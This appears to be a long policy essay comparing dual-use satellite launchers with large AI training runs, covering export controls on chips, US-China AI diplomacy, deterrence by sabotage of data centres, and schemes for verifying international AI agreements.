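Some diplomats between the world wars thought it was hopeless to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said a weapon was offensive or defensive depending on which end of it one was looking at. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that a blurred line still leaves many cases clearly on one side or the other. Jervis mostly agreed with Simon, since forts cannot invade anyone and heavy mobile guns are especially useful for breaking through forts. But he warned that context can reverse these inferences,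 since Hitler also built forts, partly to keep France from interfering while he expanded elsewhere.

His most useful idea for satellite launchers is that states pay special attention to actions that a peaceful state would not take. A railway with no commercial value alarms the neighbours more than one that carries freight. In the worked example's terms, a state without a hostile aim would almost never take such an action, so the ratio is large. A high-speed re-entry test is like the railway with no commercial value if the country brings nothing back from orbit, whereas an ordinary satellite launch has a peaceful use.

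Someone still has to decide that an action has no innocent use, and that person is rarely neutral. In Jervis's example, from Persia in 1906, Britain dismissed a Russian protest by claiming that the district in question mattered to Russia only as a way to threaten India. Milhollin made a similar claim, that no country pays for long-range rockets simply to explore space. Jervis also noted that states underestimate how much they threaten others, so they misread an alarmed response as aggression.

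Even firm proof that a launch programme was meant to develop missiles would not show what the missiles were for. Jervis pointed out that land-based ICBMs can be used to retaliate against cities or to strike an enemy's missiles first. A small state with two or three ICBMs almost certainly wants them to deter attack, but that may not matter much to its neighbours.

### Vaynman and Volpe: when civilian and military uses look alike

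Jervis wrote about weapons for attack and defence, and a satellite launcher is neither. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adapts his idea to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, to explain why states manage to control some weapons by agreement and not others.

Their theory has two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian ends. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development and deployment, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. Integration is how widely a technology has spread through a country's armed forces and economy.

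| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles to an agreement: long-range rockets after 1970 | Inspection would expose too much, but states can often manage without it: warships, aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | States need intrusive inspection and can tolerate it: nuclear materials | "Dead zone", where states need inspection but will not accept it: cyber weapons, most drones, satellites after 1970 |

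They tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, splitting some by period to make 29 cases, and found strong support in 23 of them. However, the same two people rated the technologies and interpreted the negotiations, and they knew how each negotiation had ended.

A 1962 American intelligence estimate found that Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze. The Americans wanted inspectors at both missile and space facilities, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s Soviet space launchers had grown larger to lift heavier spacecraft and flew from well-known pads, while ICBMs had moved into silos. American analysts could tell the two apart in a 1971 estimate, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections in the talks that limited ICBMs.

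Spy satellites improved in the same years, and other scholars give them much of the credit. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate relied on physical differences between the rockets, not on sharper pictures. Both probably mattered, because a difference such as a silo could be seen only from overhead.

The rating of rockets as easy to tell apart for the whole period from 1970 to 2020, which includes the years when governments argued over Unha and Simorgh, fits the superpowers much better than it fits newcomers. American and Soviet space launchers diverged from missiles because each country had large programmes of both and the money to specialise. A state with a single family of engines is closer to the Soviet Union of 1962. The right rating can also differ within one country, as it does for Simorgh and Qaem-100, so it would be better to rate each rocket than to rate rockets as a class.

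Vaynman and Volpe also expect military uses of artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone, and suggest that states limit harmful behaviour instead of the technology itself.

### Why inspection can show too little or too much

Foreigners who inspect a launcher can learn only from what they are allowed to see. North Korea showed visitors the Unha-3 and a model of its satellite in 2012, and they left knowing little more about the rocket's purpose. An inspector at a launch pad cannot see a re-entry vehicle stored elsewhere, and cannot tell whether the country will later write guidance software for a missile or what its leaders will decide.

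Factory visits are of limited help. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to check about 7,000 German factories for banned arms production. Vaynman and Volpe describe in the online appendix to their article how the inspectors struggled to tell weapons machinery from general-purpose machinery because many machines could do both kinds of work. One firm, Rhein-Metall, made artillery under the guise of railway work.

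More thorough inspections could reveal too much. To settle a programme's purpose, an inspector would need to see the engines, motor casings, guidance units and staff, which in many countries also serve the missile force. The Reagan administration made this argument about satellites in 1984, when it told Congress that inspections to enforce a ban on anti-satellite weapons could create "an unacceptable risk" to American secrets. When the Soviet Union wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, American negotiators could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless.

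States have accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear plants because, according to Vaynman and Volpe, inspecting the plants reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. By their measure, long-range rockets should be nearly as easy to inspect, since they too have few uses. But the number of uses a technology has is a poor guide to what a weak state fears from inspection. A small missile force survives by hiding, so an enemy could use a list of its factories and bases to choose targets, even if the technology has no other use. Iran's space sites came under attack in 2026, and a government that expects such attacks has a good reason to refuse inspectors whether or not it is cheating.

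Inspecting only the payload before a launch would rule out a hidden re-entry vehicle on that flight and reveal little about the rocket, but it would not stop engineers from learning about staging or engines. Elleman's proposed limit on the size of Iran's solid motors did not require on-site inspections.

### Objections

There are too few cases to replace the invented numbers with measured ones. Most of the precedents in the Heritage Foundation's *The Real World* are missiles that became launchers, including France's Diamant, which reached orbit in 1965. These don't help estimate how often launchers become missiles.

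Japan, India, Iran and North Korea each reached orbit before they flew a missile of ICBM range, and as far as outsiders know, none turned that launcher into an ICBM. Four cases are weak evidence for a general rule. Even if one in three such states converted its launcher, there would be about a 20% chance that none of these four did. The cases also aren't independent, since Iran and North Korea shared engines and all four states faced export controls or American pressure.

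Once analysts announce that they are looking for re-entry tests or silos, a government that wants to hide a missile programme knows to avoid them, so their absence becomes weaker evidence that no such programme exists. This is less of a problem for signs that are hard to fake, such as weak upper stages.

A government may also respond strongly to weak evidence because it considers ignoring a real missile programme worse than punishing a harmless space programme. Let M be the harm from the first mistake and F the harm from the second. If the response would work, it makes sense to respond when the probability of a missile aim exceeds F ÷ (F + M). If M is nine times F, the threshold is 10%, and the government in the worked example should have responded before the launch. If M and F are equal, the threshold is 50%, and it should not respond even after the launch. The launch raised the probability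 from 40% to 43%, so it would change the decision only if the threshold lay between those figures.

The size of F depends on the response. A mistaken diplomatic protest does little harm, while bombing a research centre that turns out to be civilian does a great deal. M depends on how long a government can safely wait. Jervis compared Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, which could wait for a threat to become clear before acting, with Austria, which its neighbours could ruin in that time. The United States is in roughly Britain's position when a new ICBM still needs years of visible flight tests. Israel and Japan have less time because they are already within range of their rivals' shorter-range missiles, although a satellite launch adds little to that danger.

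False alarms do harm that is easy to leave out of F. Jervis warned that if a state wrongly decides its rival is aggressive, it will arm more freely and give the rival a reason to do the same. A government that was only hedging might then decide to build the missile.

Being able to build an ICBM quickly does not make a country likely to build one. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, who led US Strategic Command, wrote that Iran's work on launchers would "likely shorten the timeline to produce an ICBM". Army Recognition's *Is the US right to see an intercontinental ballistic missile threat* quoted him and then reported American concern that Iran was developing missiles under cover of satellite launches. Cotton's statement was about how long Iran would need, and it could be true of a country with no interest in ICBMs. American air intelligence had used nearly the same wording in 2017 and 2020, and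 the wording could stay the same because it did not depend on what Iran wanted.

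## 2022 to 2026: large AI training described as civilian or commercial

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot starts as a huge set of nearly random numbers, called weights. To train it, a developer feeds it text, pictures and computer code, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of words. The largest models need tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. In January 2025 the US government set a threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 training calculations. By a rough estimate, 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading type in 2023, would take about 100 days to do that many and draw about 40 megawatts, as much as a town. The resulting general model can translate, write programs or answer chemistry questions, and its developer does not have to decide in advance who will use it or for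 what.

A large training run, like a satellite launch, looks much the same whether or not an army will benefit, so a rival government has difficulty judging its purpose. The United States has responded mainly by restricting access to the chips used for training.

### The American chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) said that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and watch its citizens. It also cited China's announced aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

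The bureau admitted in the rule that it often could not tell what a buyer wanted the technology for. Existing controls on Americans who helped foreign weapons programmes generally applied only if they knew about the forbidden use. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which shares technology between civilian firms and the armed forces, made it "more difficult to tell" which items were for such uses. The bureau therefore required Americans to get a licence before helping to make the most advanced chips in China, even if they could not determine the precise use. Officials would refuse most applications to export the chips themselves. The founders of the MTCR had dealt with the same uncertainty in 1987 by treating satellite launchers as missiles.

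The bureau's evidence was strongest for supercomputers. Four of the Chinese organisations covered by the rule had been on an American trade blacklist since 2015 because officials believed their supercomputers were used in work on nuclear explosives. But simulating a weapon is different from training a language model, even if similar chips can do both, and the rule's preamble did not name any commercial model trained for the Chinese army.

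A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) said that China wanted chips to develop AI models that would help it surpass the military power of the United States and its allies. The introduction stated this aim as fact without citing a Chinese source. The official argument had moved from computers the Chinese military was believed to be using already to models it might use later.

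The bureau also checks foreign buyers' premises, which gives it some evidence of its own. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a buyer would go on a list of unverified companies if its government blocked a check for 60 days, and could be put on the full blacklist after another 60 days. On the day of the announcement, the bureau added 31 companies to the unverified list and removed nine that had met its requirements. A blocked check is weak evidence about the company, though, because the government decides whether to block it.

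Later administrations changed both the controls and the reasons for them.

| Date | What needed a licence | Main stated concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Weapons design, military modernisation, surveillance |
| October 2023 | Similar items, with simpler chip thresholds and more countries | AI models that would strengthen China's military |
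| January 2025 | Chips for most of the world, above set quantities, and the weights of the most advanced closed models | Misuse by adversaries, and keeping the American lead |
| May 2025 | Chips, if the seller knows a model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence | Training on behalf of Chinese parties |
| November 2026 | Chips for five more countries, except for companies based in the United States | Chinese firms' use of American chips in overseas data centres |

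The outgoing Biden administration issued the January 2025 rule. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said it would keep frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries, and spoke of a responsibility "to preserve and extend American AI leadership". The rule, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), set quotas by location. For example, a company with the widest permission to build data centres abroad had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. The rule did not control models whose weights anyone can download, because a licence requirement could not have stopped any army from obtaining them.

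The Trump administration dropped this approach four months later. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told the Bureau of Industry and Security not to enforce the rule. The bureau's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (13 May 2025) warned that training models for Chinese parties could help weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and that sellers who knew of such a use might need a licence. This made purpose the test again, much as the UN Security Council had done for Iran when it replaced "capable" with "designed to be capable". The bureau had found that test inadequate in 2022, since a seller seldom knows what a model will be used for.

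In November 2026 the United States returned to restricting chip exports by destination. A new rule, described in Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, required licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The same week, Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That delay fits the aim of staying ahead better than the fear of weapons. A chip that can help design a warhead in 2026 can still do so in 2029, but selling it then would reduce the American lead less.

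The controls may also have encouraged China to make its own chips. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. By June 2025 Nvidia was saying that only competitors such as Huawei still served China's data centres. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, but there was a precedent in India, which made its own launcher parts when suppliers refused to sell them.

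### What each government says AI is for

Neither government describes its AI programme as purely civilian. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order Trump signed on 24 November, said that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and called for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project. The order tells the Department of Energy to build a computing platform, train scientific models on federal data, and use them in fields such as biotechnology, fusion and semiconductors. It lists stronger national security among the expected benefits. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) added that the country had to "win and stay ahead in the AI race".

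Most of the subjects named in the order are civilian, but the Department of Energy also maintains America's nuclear weapons, and its weapons laboratories have some of the country's largest supercomputers. If a Chinese order gave the same task to China's nuclear weapons laboratories, American officials would probably cite it as military-civil fusion. Jervis's warning that states underestimate how much they threaten others applies here.

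China's national AI plan of July 2017 set the goal of leading the world by 2030. It dealt mainly with industry, science and public services, but it also called for closer sharing of AI between the military and civilian sectors. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focused on using AI in the economy, public services and government. Foreign ministry statements emphasise civilian aims even more. In February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had drawn worldwide attention, the spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China promoted inclusive development, open-source models and help for poorer countries, according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines, says FM* (2025). The ministry's statements to foreigners are therefore a poor summary of the 2017 plan, which is public.

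In April 2026 the United States accused China of taking the intellectual property of American AI laboratories. According to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026), Guo called the charge "utterly groundless" and urged Washington to stop "technological coercion". He spoke hours after DeepSeek released a new model, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft baseless* (2026). Guo objected to Washington's motives, implying that American security arguments were an excuse for holding China back, but he did not accuse American companies of hiding weapons work behind commercial products.

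### The DeepSeek accusation

In June 2025 an unnamed senior State Department official made the most specific American charge against a Chinese AI company, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so. The Reuters report, which NDTV published in India as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, also contains separate accusations that DeepSeek passed user data to the surveillance authorities and tried to get around the chip controls.

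In support of the first accusation, the official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and organisations linked to China's defence industry. Reuters could not verify the records. Even if the count is right, it is weak evidence that the company cooperated, because DeepSeek's models were free to download and an army would probably want a good free model anyway. The official also said that the help went "above and beyond" open access and included technology services to PLA research institutions. Such services would be much better evidence, but the only public source for them is the official's statement.

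The official also accused DeepSeek of trying to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain restricted chips, but would not say whether it had succeeded. Three other sources told Reuters that the company did have H100 chips acquired after the United States had banned their sale to China, though far fewer than the 50,000 that a rival's chief executive had claimed. Nvidia replied that, according to its review, DeepSeek had used H800 chips that it had bought lawfully. A hidden stock of better chips might help explain how DeepSeek trained a leading model with only $5.58 million of computing, a figure that many experts doubted. But a company with no military customers would want better chips just as much, so smuggling, though a breach of export rules, would be very little evidence of a military purpose.

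DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions about its chips or its privacy practices. On 26 June a spokesman for China's defence ministry, Senior Colonel Zhang Xiaogang, said, "We object to any slander and smear against the Chinese side." Jiang (2025), in *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*, calls this a brief rebuttal. The quoted remark did not address the procurement records or the services. The United States had not put DeepSeek on a trade blacklist when Reuters published the story. An outsider can learn little from an anonymous accusation and a general denial, but some dealings between DeepSeek and the PLA now look more likely than not.

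Dealings with the military would not set DeepSeek apart from its American competitors. By mid-July 2025 the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The difference is in openness, since the Pentagon announced its contracts, whereas the PLA's dealings with DeepSeek became known through an American official.

Chinese companies could train on American chips without smuggling them. According to the Reuters report, they could legally rent the same chips in data centres outside China, unless the company was on a blacklist or the chips' exporter knew that the work would help develop weapons of mass destruction. Malaysia's trade ministry was then investigating a Chinese company that was reportedly using Nvidia servers there to train a language model. The November 2026 rule was aimed at this kind of arrangement.

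### The talks that began in September 2026

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are worded almost identically except that the Chinese one uses "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying that it "respects the US side's wording".

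*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments were to hold their next exchange by November. Specialists did not expect them to discuss technology sharing or a full set of rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, thought the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

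In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a slightly wider agenda, in which he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Within a week of that report, the Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and its foreign ministry also objected.

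Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the words quoted by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". In the vaguer Chinese version, Xi called for joint work against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Neither Rediff's quotation from the state news agency Xinhua nor Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) mentions military decisions. The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. On the same day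 Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

None of these steps requires either government to say what a particular model is for. An incident channel deals with what AI systems do, and Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement deals with how armies use them. If his version is right, the two leaders have accepted that their armed forces use AI by agreeing on how they should use it, which makes it harder to describe either country's AI as wholly civilian.

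### Is "cover" the right word?

Cover in the strict sense means a false announced purpose, like Discoverer's, and large AI training fits that description poorly. Trump compares such training to the Manhattan Project, and China's 2017 plan openly includes the armed forces. A government that wanted to hide a military aim would avoid such statements. The State Department official did not claim that DeepSeek's products were a front. DeepSeek had tens of millions of daily users, which is evidence of a real civilian product, just as a working satellite is evidence of a real space programme.

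The American case against China is closer to the claim that a real civilian programme also helps the military. The bureau made this argument in 2022, and it does not depend on anyone having lied. In January 2025 Matthew Borman, a Commerce Department official, called AI "quintessential dual-use" technology, and "dual-use" describes the problem better than "cover" does. "Hedge" fits less well, because it implies that military use depends on a later decision, and the bureau said in its 2022 rule that China's military was already using advanced computing.

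The word "cover" may still suit particular transactions. A shell company that buys chips for a hidden owner disguises who the buyer is. A company that rents a foreign data centre for a commercial project, and then trains a model there for an intelligence service, disguises the purpose too. Export officials have good reason to look for such cases, but finding one would not show that the rest of a country's AI industry was a pretence.

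Private ownership makes intent harder to judge, because a company and its government can have different aims. India's space agency and its defence laboratories belonged to the same state, so it made sense to ask what India intended. DeepSeek might want only customers, while Chinese officials see its models as a military asset. Reuters noted that Chinese law requires companies to give the government data on request, so DeepSeek's intentions offer limited reassurance. American companies can refuse military contracts more easily than Chinese companies can, but several wanted them.

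Officials who look for a precedent usually choose a great national project. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme, according to the American Institute of Physics. Of the two, only the Manhattan Project used a cover, building a weapon in secret under a deliberately dull name. Apollo was a public contest for prestige, and its Saturn rockets never became missiles.

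None of the officials quoted here compared AI training with satellite launches. Vaynman and Volpe come closer, since their theory covers both long-range rockets and military AI, but they asked which weapons states can control by agreement, not whether a commercial training run could serve as cover for a military one.

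## Where the comparison between AI training and satellite launchers holds and fails

Satellite launchers and large AI models both come from industries that can also serve an army, so the comparison is strongest for factories, equipment and people. It is weaker for the final steps that turn a civilian product into a weapon, and for how much of those steps a rival can see.

| | Satellite launcher | Large AI model |
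| --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce inputs | Engines, motor casings, guidance units | Advanced chips and the power to run them |
| What a military programme can reuse | Staging, tanks, engines, trained crews | Chips, trained engineers, and often the model itself |
| What is still missing for a weapon | Re-entry vehicle, new guidance software, flight tests | Further training or links to military systems; for some uses, nothing |
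| What outsiders can see | Every launch, its path and its orbit | Buildings, cooling equipment, power supply |
| Making more | Workers have to build each rocket | Anyone with the weights can copy them, but running many copies takes many chips |
| Usual owner | A space agency or the armed forces | A private company |

### Inputs, skills and hedges

The same engine factory can supply a launcher or a missile, and the same cluster of advanced chips can train a model that translates contracts or one that searches software for weaknesses. But chips come from far fewer suppliers than rocket parts do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processor chips. Three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Export officials can therefore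 watch the chip trade much more closely than they could watch the trade in the pressure sensors and other ordinary commercial goods used in North Korea's Unha launcher.

Skills carry over as well. Engineers who train a large model for any purpose learn to clean data, spread one calculation across thousands of chips, and restart it when hardware fails. More carries over than with rockets, because a missile team that learns from a launcher still has to design and build its own missile, while a military laboratory can start from a finished general model and train it a little further. This fine-tuning usually takes far less computing than the original run.

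A large AI programme can also be both a real business and a hedge, and it is a cheaper hedge than a launcher because customers and investors pay for most AI training. Governments paid for nearly every early space programme, so critics such as Milhollin could ask why a poor country wanted one. The commercial reason for AI training is so obvious that an outsider can't argue that the spending must have a military purpose.

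### The step to a weapon

India put a satellite into orbit in 1980 but did not fly a missile built on the same first stage until 1989. Its engineers first had to build a heat shield and better guidance, which gave rivals time, and rivals could also gather evidence by watching the flight that tested them.

Some commercial AI models may have no such gap. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capability under its own safety framework, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI sells Astra to the public with safeguards that make it refuse advanced cyber requests. These safeguards limit who can use the ability, but the model already has it. To use it militarily, a government would need the company's permission or cooperation, which it could get without a factory, a test site or a visible trial.

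OpenAI made the classification itself. A company benefits from appearing to have the most powerful model, but OpenAI also had to restrict its product because of the label, and companies rarely do that for publicity alone.

Purpose is also harder to define for such a model than for a rocket. A satellite and a warhead are different objects that need different flight paths, whereas in cyber work the same search finds a flaw that one person will repair and another will exploit. Whether the work is defence or attack depends on who asked for it and what they do next, so even complete knowledge of a training run would not show which purpose the model will serve.

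The comparison with rockets holds better for some military uses of AI than for others. An army that wants a model to steer drones or pick out targets has to connect it to sensors and weapons, test the result in the field and train people to rely on it. Foreign observers might notice the field tests, as they notice flight tests. Cyber attacks, analysis of intercepted messages and weapons research need much less equipment around the model, and for these uses a rival can infer least from a civilian label.

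### What a rival can see

A rocket launch is easier to observe than an AI training run. Satellites detect the launch, radars track it, and analysts can count failures as well as successes. A data centre runs all day, and the same chips may train a model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite pictures to identify sites that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a government that searched harder would find more. Satellite pictures reliably show data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly because their cooling equipment is visible. A site that could complete a training run of 10^26 calculations in about 100 days draws roughly 40 megawatts.

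The pictures show that the chips could do such a run, but not that they did. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says that observing another state without its cooperation reveals only "the broad shape" of its activity, such as how much it invests in chips and power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes "a large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used".

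A new data centre is weak evidence of a military aim. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a government with a military aim would have a large one on its territory, and a 90% chance that a country with only commercial aims would. By Bayes' rule, an observer who initially thought a military aim 40% likely would raise that estimate to 41% on seeing the data centre. A satellite launch is about as uninformative, but a launcher programme can also produce a re-entry test, which a satellite seldom requires. No known outside sign of AI training separates the two aims as sharply. A huge model that never reached any customer might look suspicious, like Jervis's railway with no commercial value, but companies also hold models back because they are unfinished, unsafe or too expensive to run.

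AI models are easier to examine than rockets in one respect. When a company publishes a model's weights, any foreign government can download the model and test it for as long as it likes, whereas North Korea never handed over an Unha rocket for inspection. Several leading Chinese companies publish weights. Testing shows what the released model can do, but not whether the company has kept another model private, and Baker and colleagues note that it may not reveal how the developer trained the released one.

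Private ownership also makes it harder to judge what a country intends to do with its chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Even a complete list of owners would reveal little about who uses the chips, because many of these companies rent them out. A rival therefore has to follow the companies, their tenants and the ministries that buy from them, whereas an observer of Iran's launchers had to follow only two or three organisations. The US Department of Energy's supercomputers are an exception, since a ministry owns them and its weapons work is public knowledge.

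### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) considers what rivals might do with such poor evidence. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in nearly every field.

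*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument as follows. A state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons so fast that even nuclear deterrence might fail. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use the system peacefully, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with military strikes. They could carry out the threat because the largest data centres are hard to put underground, company security is poor and the chip supply is fragile. If every state knows this, no state gains by racing. This result is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

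This reasoning is close to the suspicious reading of satellite launchers, since the threat depends on what the project could do and hardly at all on its owner's stated aim. But the three authors wanted states to learn to tell dangerous projects from acceptable ones, which would lower the risk of strikes on data centres that only serve consumers.

Critics doubt that states could tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is close to superintelligence, and prepare sabotage, when China is really building a national cloud computing service. Officials could also miss a new method that needs few chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised both the Biden and Trump administrations in this way, because officials had been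 watching chips, computing and data centres more closely than research ideas.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also warned of attacks based on poor intelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a member of that group, argues that evidence reliable enough to justify starting a war is hard to imagine, in part because there is "no obvious threshold" for an attack. It also argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of sites involved without nuclear weapons. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, treats the difficulty of seeing a rival cross the threshold as an important limit on comparisons with nuclear weapons.

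Laboratory security is another difficulty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that deterrence by sabotage needs security strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for foreign governments to follow progress and interfere. Few companies could deliberately aim for that level, and a company that improved its security for ordinary reasons might alarm a rival government that had been relying on spies.

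Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted their plan. They also name an activity worth deterring, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. Another critic, David Abecassis, had objected that this might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months or years. They add that a warning can work without an exact threshold, since no rival has tested how the United States would respond to a cyberattack that brought down its power grid.

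I think the best part of their reply is that it draws the red line at an activity, which removes the need to judge purpose. If AI systems are designing their own successors without supervision, it matters little whether the company hopes to sell the result. But such research uses the same chips and buildings as any other AI work, so a rival would need sources inside the company to know that the line had been crossed. The comparison with the power grid doesn't help with this, because a blackout is visible to everyone.

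The claimed stakes make weak evidence more dangerous. By the earlier rule for weighing a false alarm against a missed threat, a government would act at a probability of 1% if it believed a rival's success would harm it 99 times as much as a mistaken attack. Almost any large cluster in a rival's territory would pass that threshold. The main restraint is that a mistaken attack on a nuclear power would also do enormous harm, though a mistaken attack on a weaker country would do less. Hendrycks and Khoja compare their plan to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development by force. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, a civilian space research centre was among the buildings damaged.

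In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take the opposite approach. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and setbacks, much as protected nuclear forces made the Cold War more stable. A state that can survive falling behind for a while has less need to guess what its rival's data centres are for. Resilience would do little, though, against a rival whose lead really was decisive.

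### What verification could establish

States that agreed on limits could let one another check compliance, which would reveal more than outside spying. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for verifying international agreements on AI. The table shows how many of the proposals include each of seven measures. The last two columns are a judgement based on what each measure records.

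| Measure | Proposals that include it | Could it establish the scale of training? | Could it establish the purpose? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite pictures | 6 | Roughly, from the size of sites | No |
| Register of where chips are | 7 | Gives an upper limit | No |
| Reports of computing used | 5 | Yes, if someone checks them | Only what the owner declares |
| On-site inspectors | 7 | Yes, at the sites they visit | Partly |
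| Rerunning parts of a declared training run | 3 | Yes | Partly, if inspectors may examine the data |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 4 | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Most of these schemes depend on counting chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes records that follow each chip from factory to data centre, factory inspections that use cameras and staff interviews, and a shared list of export controls. The shared list would be the closest counterpart to the MTCR and would have the same weakness, because little stops a member from changing its mind later.

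A complete count of a country's chips limits how much training it could have done. If 30,000 H100 chips need about 100 days for 10^26 calculations, a country with 100,000 of them could do at most about 12 runs of that size in a year. If inspectors confirmed that declared work had used enough computing for ten such runs, the country could have hidden no more than two. Harack and colleagues argue more generally that the more of a fixed stock of computing an agreement accounts for, the less is left for anything forbidden. Rocket inspectors never had such a limit, because the number of engines a country has does not limit what it learns from flying them.

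Inspectors need closer access to learn what kind of work the chips are doing. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require continuous checks inside declared sites. According to its explanatory notes, power use, heat and network traffic measured from outside give only "some clues". According to the paper, reasonable assurance would probably require some combination of sealed cameras, monitoring features in the chips and inspectors on site. The paper notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, already runs more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors around the world.

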